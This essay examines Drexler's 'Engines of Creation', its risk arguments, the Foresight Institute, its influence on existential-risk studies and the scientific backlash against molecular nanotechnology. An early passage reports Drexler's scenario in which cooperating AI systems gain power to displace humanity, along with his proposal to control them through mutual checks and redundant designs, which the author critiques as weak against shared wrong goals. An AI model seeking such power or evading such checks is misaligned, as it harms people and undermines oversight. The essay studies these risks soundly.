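The attention to grey goo hid how little of the book's argument depended on it. McCray notes that *Engines* first appeared with the subtitle "Challenges and Choices of the Last Technological Revolution", which was later replaced by "The Coming Era of Nanotechnology". He thinks the first subtitle was closer to Drexler's original intention to write about technology in general.

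Chapter 11 covers accidents and abuse involving both replicators and artificial intelligence. Drexler thought that AI systems working together might out-think whole societies and, depending on their goals, could gain enough knowledge and power "to displace us". People would therefore have to make thinking machines into "law-abiding citizens", and he was fairly confident that they could. Some parts of a system could check the others, and engineers could run several independently designed systems side by side so that they would be unlikely to share a mistake. His confidence is easier to accept for faulty components than for goals, because independently designed systems would still agree with each other if they were all trained to pursue the same wrong goal.

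Drexler wrote most about the danger from governments. A state that built the first assemblers could mass-produce its existing weapons in better materials within days. It could also prepare designs in advance, including programmable germs, and build them as soon as the assemblers worked. Unlike nuclear weapons, which can only destroy things, tiny machines could also spy on people, drug them or alter their brains, so a government could use them to rule.

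Drexler then made the less familiar argument that a state with assemblers and advanced AI would not need workers. Rulers have always needed people to work, fight and pay taxes, and this has given even badly treated populations some protection. Without that need, a state that existed to serve its citizens could set them free, but one that existed to exploit them could, he wrote, "simply discard people". He thought such a state was more likely to kill its population than enslave it, and in an aside he found some consolation in that.

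Any technology that made human labour unnecessary and gave a few people control of force would create this danger, even without replicators. Drexler could therefore drop the self-copying assembler from his designs and still believe that molecular manufacturing was dangerous.

### What Drexler wanted to do about it

Drexler expected a dangerous period after the first assemblers appeared. A harmful replicator would be much easier to design than a defence against it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system, and nobody could build the defence without assemblers. So the "leading force", his term for whoever developed assemblers first, would have to gain time.

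Several of his methods were technical. Engineers could give a replicator a counter that stops it after a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature. They could store several copies of its instructions and have it correct any differences, so that it would not evolve. The public would get "limited assemblers", which could make houses or computers but which nobody could reprogram without special tools.

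Researchers needed more freedom than that, so Drexler designed a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb. It would plug into a computer, and its user would steer a molecular arm inside it with a joystick. The working space would be no wider than a human hair, surrounded by layers of sensors, a diamond shell and a charge that would destroy everything inside if anyone tried to break in. Only information could leave the laboratory. He thought people could use it to test "even voracious replicators, in complete safety".

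Sealed laboratories are vulnerable because information can leave them. Someone who built a voracious replicator in one would have a working design, and would then need only an unrestricted assembler. Drexler did not expect to keep such assemblers out of the wrong hands for ever. He suggested destroying the records of how the first ones were made, but admitted that this and the other controls could only delay independent development.

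Drexler's permanent answer was the "active shield", a population of defensive machines that would hunt dangerous replicators roughly as white blood cells hunt germs. As evidence that it could work, he pointed out that living things still defend themselves fairly well after more than a billion years of attack by viruses and bacteria. But a species can survive when the immune systems of many individuals fail, whereas there is only one biosphere. Drexler replied that the defenders would have an enormous head start. If automated engineering ran a million times faster than human engineers, one year of it would give them a million years of progress. The shield therefore depended on having very capable and trustworthy AI first.

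In chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation*, fourteen years before Joy proposed relinquishment, Drexler considered and rejected the idea of stopping the research. He argued that if citizens persuaded a democracy to stop, a more repressive state would take the lead. He thought a worldwide treaty would be better, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology by small and useful steps, so negotiators would find no obvious place to draw the line. Inspectors can look for reactors and missiles, but they could hardly find every microscopic machine or piece of software. Enforcing a ban by war would mean conquering countries with nuclear weapons. He did see a use for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" that held back particular threats until defences were ready.

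Drexler thought secret development was no better, because the Soviet Union would find out and might attack while it still could. A balance of power would be unstable because falling one day behind could be fatal. He wanted the democracies to keep their lead, work as openly as they could, invite Soviet cooperation and avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory.

This fits badly with the previous chapter, where Drexler expected that the leading force, if it doubted the outcome of an arms race, would use its military advantage to make sure "that no opponents are allowed to catch up". His shields were more likely to succeed if that happened, because they would then only have to stop what small groups could build in secret. But a rival government that read both chapters would have little reason to feel safe. Drexler relied on strong institutions with fixed aims to reassure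 it, and he didn't explain how to create them.

Chapter 13 describes a more modest institution, which Drexler called a "fact forum". He thought that governments would have to answer technical questions, such as how safe a replicator was, and that they were bad at it. He took up a proposal by the physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz, who had failed to get a proper hearing when he argued that NASA could reach the Moon more cheaply with several smaller rockets. Each side in a dispute would list the facts it considered most important. A referee would then look for statements that both could accept, and a panel of experts from related fields would write an opinion on the rest, without recommending any policy. Ford, Carter and Reagan all endorsed a version of this as presidential candidates, but none of them acted on it as president.

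### Drexler and the study of existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Chapter 11 covers both. Drexler wrote that replicators could end life, giving nuclear war "some company as a potential cause of extinction", and that states could rule permanently. The chapter can naturally be read as an early work on existential risk, and there is some direct evidence that it influenced later works.

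The best evidence concerns the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 paper *Existential Risks* did much to establish the term "existential risk". He first presented it at a meeting of Foresight, Drexler's organisation, which he described to a mailing list on 12 May 2001 as "the most recent Foresight gathering". In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a post on Foresight's website, he suggested that it might become a Foresight white paper. The abstract he circulated that May opened with nanotechnology and machine intelligence, the two technologies in chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, but the published abstract puts "well-known threats such as nuclear holocaust" ahead of them.

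Bostrom also took particular ideas from *Engines*. In his paper, he treats the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and accidental "gray goo" as separate risks and ranks misuse as more probable. He cites Drexler for the term "active shield" and repeats his point that the defence would be harder to build than the weapon. Bostrom (2009) cited *Engines* again for the claim that molecular nanotechnology might produce weapons far more destructive than thermonuclear bombs. Drexler later became a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford. According to EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, his more recent research has focused on risks from AI.

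Other similarities are weaker evidence of Drexler's influence. Bostrom's recommendation to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones resembles Drexler's targeted delay, but two people who believed that a general ban would fail could easily have reached that idea independently. The belief that extinction would be a special kind of moral disaster was also older than *Engines*. Jonathan Schell had made the case about nuclear war in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), and Drexler, in his own comparison, assumed that his readers already worried about the bomb. The bibliography of the encyclopedia entry *Extinction, Human* lists *Engines* alongside work on asteroid impacts, particle colliders and the philosophy of human extinction. Drexler was one of several sources for the field, contributing one of its early scenarios and some of its ideas about defence.

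In a note to his 2012 essay, McCray mentions the Singularity Institute, a Californian group that wanted to develop "friendly artificial intelligence", among organisations with ideas similar to those of his visioneers. He is tracing a shared enthusiasm for technology there, and does not discuss whether these groups also inherited Drexler's fears.

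## Who took up Drexler's ideas and who shut them out

In 1985 Drexler moved from Massachusetts to Silicon Valley with Christine Peterson, then his wife. She had a chemical engineering degree from MIT and, like him, had been active in the L5 Society for years. He finished *Engines of Creation* in California, and in 1986 they founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto. Their new neighbours included many programmers, who took to molecular manufacturing much more readily than chemists did.

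### Foresight and its friends

Drexler and Peterson recruited first from the space movement, but they wanted an organisation that dealt with ideas and was less of a mass movement than the L5 Society. James Bennett, a space entrepreneur who helped them start Foresight, told McCray that they treated the older groups as "a mine for lessons learned rather than an exact template". They had good reason not to copy those groups, since quarrels over the commercial and military use of space had split the campaign for colonies by the early 1980s, as Distillations recounts.

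Foresight held conferences whose sponsors included Apple and Sun Microsystems, and by 1993 it was offering substantial prizes, named after Feynman, for research towards atomically precise products. The winners included university and corporate researchers, so for some years Foresight connected Drexler's supporters with ordinary laboratory science.

Many of the software people came through Project Xanadu. Theodor Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" in 1965, wanted to build a worldwide network of linked documents and run it for profit. Drexler consulted for the project. He thought hypertext would speed up the growth of knowledge by making it easier to publish and evaluate ideas, much as he hoped his fact forums would. Xanadu anticipated part of the World Wide Web but became notorious for never being finished.

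John Walker, whose company Autodesk sold software for computer-aided design, put a lot of money into Xanadu. After reading *Engines*, he began supporting nanotechnology too. He had a commercial motive, because he reasoned that designing atomically precise structures would require a molecular version of his product. Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the software company Lotus, was another early donor. Bennett recalled that a more typical donor was a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his employer went public and then gave Foresight a few thousand.

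Stewart Brand, who had backed O'Neill in the 1970s, was among the first members of Foresight's board. He praised Drexler in his 1987 book on MIT's Media Lab. That year he also helped start the Global Business Network, a consultancy that later gave Foresight advice and business contacts for its first major conference, at Stanford in October 1989.

Peterson told McCray that the programmers were enthusiastic because they were used to controlling discrete things and loved the idea that "they could do with atoms what you can do with bits". She added that they knew how difficult such control was. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox and a director of Foresight, made a similar point in MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999). He said computer scientists were comfortable with self-copying assemblers because "You can do it on a computer."

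The comparison also helps explain why chemists were harder to convince. A programmer can copy a file perfectly without thinking about the physics of the circuits, because other engineers have already made them reliable. Nobody had made the chemistry inside an assembler reliable in this way. Drexler's supporters couldn't build his devices, so they modelled them on computers at places including Xerox's research centre and NASA's Ames centre. When *Nanosystems* appeared in 1992, the Association of American Publishers named it the year's best computer science book.

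Drexler's politics may also have helped. According to Reason's *Premature Prophets*, he had admired the free-market thinkers Friedrich Hayek and Robert Nozick since his student days, and he believed that material abundance would ease the conflict between libertarians and socialists. These views suited a place where many people distrusted government and expected technology to do government's work better.

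### Cryonics

Drexler's ideas also attracted supporters of cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. They had never had a good account of how the revival would work. Freezing damages tissue, and in his 1981 paper Drexler had suggested that molecular devices might eventually repair the damage. Alcor, a cryonics organisation, mentioned "molecular engineering" as a possible answer in its magazine in April 1984, two years before *Engines* gave the subject a whole chapter.

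Drexler spoke at a life extension festival at Lake Tahoe in 1985. By the late 1990s he was on the scientific advisory board of Alcor, a cryonics organization, and Merkle was one of its directors. Marvin Minsky and the Columbia physicist Gerald Feinberg, who served on Foresight's board, also publicly supported cryonics.

McCray thinks this enthusiasm for cryonics "did not help Drexler win converts among mainstream academic scientists". He then cites a 1991 comment by Calvin Quate, a Stanford engineering professor, that Drexler was "too far out" to take seriously. Quate was an expert on microscopes that can move atoms, having helped to invent one, but the quoted words don't mention cryonics. MIT Technology Review provides more direct evidence. Its reporter wrote that links with cryonics had tainted Foresight in the eyes of mainstream researchers, and described Drexler telling a scientific audience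 that the absence of cryonics from American health policy was a "national disgrace".

The association with cryonics was partly bad luck for Drexler, because his machines could work even if cryonics could not. But he had made the connection himself, and a chemist who heard him make both claims could reasonably wonder how carefully he had judged either.

### The backlash

The press was mostly kind to Drexler in the late 1980s, and there was little published criticism. When *Whole Earth Review* printed the exchange between Garfinkel and Drexler in 1990, it said in the introduction that critiques of the science had been "nonexistent in the public discourse".

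This changed in 1991, when *Science* published a profile called "The Apostle of Nanotechnology". In *The Visioneers*, McCray treats the title as an example of a common line of attack. Journalists called Drexler a messiah, a guru and a prophet, and critics compared him to Moses and John the Baptist. Phillip Barth, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, told *Science* that "you might as well call it nanoreligion". He also wondered on an internet discussion group whether "nanoism" would become the next great mass movement, after Christianity, Islam and communism.

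Such labels described Drexler's followers and had no bearing on whether a nanoscale arm could put a molecule in the right place. In 1989, a favourable article in *Time* had made the comparison before his critics did, calling *Engines* the "bible" of nanotechnologists.

Drexler also received his doctorate in 1991. MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science would not approve it, so he took the degree through the Media Lab, part of the school of architecture. MIT's record of the thesis lists the Department of Architecture. The refusal is weak evidence of the quality of the work, since a thesis that combined chemistry, mechanics and computing would have been awkward for any department. But a doctorate in architecture is unlikely to have helped his standing with chemists.

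By the late 1990s, scientists were more receptive to Foresight than to Drexler himself. About 150 people attended Foresight's 1989 conference, where more than half the talks dealt with policy, computing theory, social consequences and Drexler's own ideas. The November 1998 meeting had about 300 registered participants, more than half of them from companies, universities or government laboratories. Steven Chu, who had won a Nobel Prize the year before, gave the keynote, and the National Science Foundation sponsored a forum.

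Drexler used his lunchtime speech there to attack his critics. He said there was "no controversy" about nanotechnology, because he had asked people for technical criticisms and found none that stood up. Nobody in the audience argued with him. The reporter from MIT Technology Review thought the enthusiasts and the researchers were not engaging with each other. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who worked on self-assembling molecules, told the magazine that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise in making nanoscale structures grew. He credited Drexler with trying to imagine the nanoscale world early on.

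Fourteen months later, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. McCray writes that the scientists and officials who planned it "largely ignored" Drexler's contributions. Congress wrote the federal programme into law in 2003. According to Reason's summary of McCray's account, this official version of nanotechnology buried its origins in Drexler's work and favoured gradual advances in chemistry and physics, with products such as sunscreens and tennis balls. By 2006 one physicist in the field was calling Drexler "the name that can't be spoken in polite society".

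Drexler's grand vision alone can't explain his exclusion, because the programme's promoters also made grand promises. The White House announced the initiative as leading to "the next industrial revolution". Mihail Roco, a programme manager at the National Science Foundation, wrote of a coming "golden age" in which nanotechnology would combine with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. Officials were comfortable with promises of a transformed society as long as laboratories could already do the research behind them.

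McCray notes that Richard Smalley, later Drexler's best-known opponent, often referred to Drexler's writings when he wanted to build support for nanotechnology in the early 1990s. Smalley attended Foresight's conferences in 1995 and 1997. As late as 1999, he told MIT Technology Review that Drexler's books had had "a tremendous effect on the field", though he added that Drexler was now "almost a bystander". Two years later he published his argument that assemblers were impossible.

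Smalley may have changed his position in good faith. He could have used Drexler's book to win support for nanoscale research without accepting its engineering, and he may have looked harder at the chemistry once the public came to expect assemblers from his field. Still, the change shows that Drexler helped create support for research from which he was later excluded.

### Why scientists kept their distance

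McCray's main explanation is that Drexler published most of his technical work after he had promoted nanotechnology in a popular book. He writes in *The Visioneers* that scientists often resent colleagues who popularise, and that some think popularising should wait until the end of a research career. O'Neill became a public figure only after two decades as a respected physicist. Carl Sagan made the television series *Cosmos* in mid-career, and this supposedly kept him from being elected to the National Academy of Sciences. In the 2012 essay, McCray adds that Drexler was not doing traditional laboratory research.

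The chronology is right, except that Drexler's 1981 paper appeared in the academy's own journal five years before *Engines*. Sagan's case, however, suggests that resentment of popularisers is only part of the explanation. Sagan may have lost an honour because of his fame, but other planetary scientists went on using his research. Drexler's peers declined both to honour him and to use his work, which resentment doesn't explain as easily. It seems more important that he had no experiments for them to build on.

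According to Richard Jones's review in Soft Machines, McCray also suggests that Drexler misunderstood how science works socially because he was too influenced by the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that science advances when people make bold conjectures and others try to refute them. Someone who took this as a description of everyday science might expect experts either to refute a proposal or to accept it, and Drexler's 1998 speech fits that picture well. But scientists can also ignore a proposal and work on something more promising, as most of them did with Drexler's. Popper also wanted conjectures to be testable, so his philosophy would have given Drexler only limited support.

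Jones sees some merit in this argument but objects to McCray's account of how scientists received Drexler, which he calls "somewhat uncritical" and almost entirely centred on the United States. He thinks it shows little grasp of how academic and commercial nanotechnology grew out of many competing disciplines. He also thinks McCray passes over serious scientific questions by presenting the dispute as a largely rhetorical one between Drexler and Smalley. Jones concedes that this may be fair enough in a book about Drexler, and that he may be too sensitive because he put so much effort into his own technical critique.

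Jones also thinks that McCray relies too much on a "standard conspiracy theory", in which powerful people suppressed Drexler's ideas because runaway nanobots frightened the public and got in the way of companies that wanted to sell stain-resistant trousers. The dates mostly support Jones. Quate, Barth and Whitesides had all expressed doubts before Bill Joy's article in *Wired* made grey goo a public worry in 2000, and before there was a federal initiative to protect. Fear of a public reaction may help to explain why criticism became much more prominent after 2000, but it can't explain why chemists were cool towards Drexler a decade earlier.

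Jones then asks why no talented group anywhere has taken up Drexler's vision and made it work. He argues that science is competitive and individualistic, that neither Smalley nor Roco controls it, and that anyone who succeeded would have become famous whatever Smalley thought. This is a hard question for anyone who blames American gatekeepers, who had no authority over laboratories in Japan or Europe. Drexler's supporters also didn't depend entirely on public money. By 1999 a private company, Zyvex, had set out to build his assembler, but it has not produced one.

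But Jones's question is less decisive than he implies. Researchers become famous for finishing things, but Drexler's route required several generations of tools, each of which might take years and be of interest mainly as a step to the next. A young scientist could believe the whole plan was physically possible and still sensibly choose another subject. Competition between laboratories favors results within reach of a grant or a doctorate over projects that might take forty years.

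The lack of success is therefore strong evidence that molecular manufacturing was not close in 1986, but much weaker evidence that it is impossible. Jones reaches a similar conclusion. He doubts the fully developed version of Drexler's scheme, but he thinks the visioneers failed partly because their ideas were too futuristic, partly because the ideas were flawed in places, and partly because society could not mobilise the resources. Scientific objections and exclusion from funding could also reinforce each other, because doubts about feasibility discouraged the experiments that might have answered them.

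### Visioneers as dark matter

McCray compares visioneers to dark matter, an analogy he credits to the historian Cyrus Mody. Astronomers cannot see dark matter but infer its existence from its gravitational pull on visible galaxies. McCray suggests that visioneers similarly surround the more visible research of universities and companies and exert "a considerable pull on the public's imagination".

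McCray makes the quite modest claim that without Drexler, thousands of researchers would still be doing nanoscale science today, but the field might have another name or be more fragmented. The evidence that Drexler influenced the name is good. A Japanese engineer, Norio Taniguchi, coined "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining, but Drexler popularized the word. There is also reasonable evidence that he helped attract political interest, since Smalley used his books to do so and Senator Al Gore invited him to a congressional hearing in 1992. McCray's analogy works less well for the experiments, because the inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope owed nothing to Drexler.

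McCray acknowledges that visioneers could be naive and hubristic, but points out that established scientists could be too. The well-connected physicist Edward Teller, for example, wanted to dig harbours with nuclear explosions. According to Distillations, McCray concludes that a varied group of problem solvers would benefit what he calls the "technological ecosystem". This is plausible, but it doesn't help a funder decide which outsiders to support or how much to spend on them.

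Jones is less generous about the results. McCray suggests that O'Neill's vision of private spaceflight was partly realised in 2004, when SpaceShipOne carried a pilot to the edge of space. In Soft Machines, Jones replies that the US government's X-15 rocket aircraft had done much the same in 1963. He finds this ironic because he thinks the small-state politics many visioneers favoured has left societies unable to carry out projects as large as those the visioneers imagined.

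### A lesson for AI researchers

In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser (2013) asked whether political and business leaders would handle human-level AI safely without special efforts. He listed nanotechnology among the possible historical parallels. The post requested help with research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which McCray mentions under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. An interview in io9 identifies Muehlhauser as the institute's executive director.

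In the comments, Muehlhauser collected passages from audiobooks that might bear on the question, including four from *The Visioneers*. Two are about O'Neill's optimistic calculations, one is about the religious labels, and one is about Drexler popularising his ideas too early. He said he was only collecting the material, not analysing it. In a later post, *Elites and AI*, he gave his own answer about leaders as "probably not", but nothing links it to McCray's book in particular.

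Four years later, Muehlhauser (2017) drew a clearer lesson in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a report for Open Philanthropy on how young fields grow and what donors can do to help. He chose his cases partly for their resemblance to AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology were his examples of especially slow growth, and he thought they might have failed in similar ways.

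He argues that advocates in both fields sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work. This irritated scientists in the nearest established field, who saw speculation getting more attention than their own research and sometimes wrongly assumed it was also getting a lot of money. The advocates were also dismissive of these scientists, the people they most needed to recruit, and the scientists then worked to keep them out.

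Muehlhauser says that doubts about feasibility might entirely explain the slow growth, and that he is "very uncertain" whether the other factors made much difference. His detailed examples of exclusion all concern cryonics and come from a cryonicist's account. They include blocked memberships in professional societies and a threatened boycott of the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. For nanotechnology, he mainly mentions Drexler's exclusion from the federal initiative, which he wrongly dates to President Bush in 2003.

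His report also does not independently confirm McCray's explanation, because he lists *The Visioneers* among his sources and had years earlier copied out its passage on early popularising. But in his wider survey, he found that the obvious ways to build a field, such as conferences and courses, often work. Drexler and Foresight had tried both, and had also offered prizes. They brought scientists to Palo Alto, but most of those scientists went home and continued with their own research.
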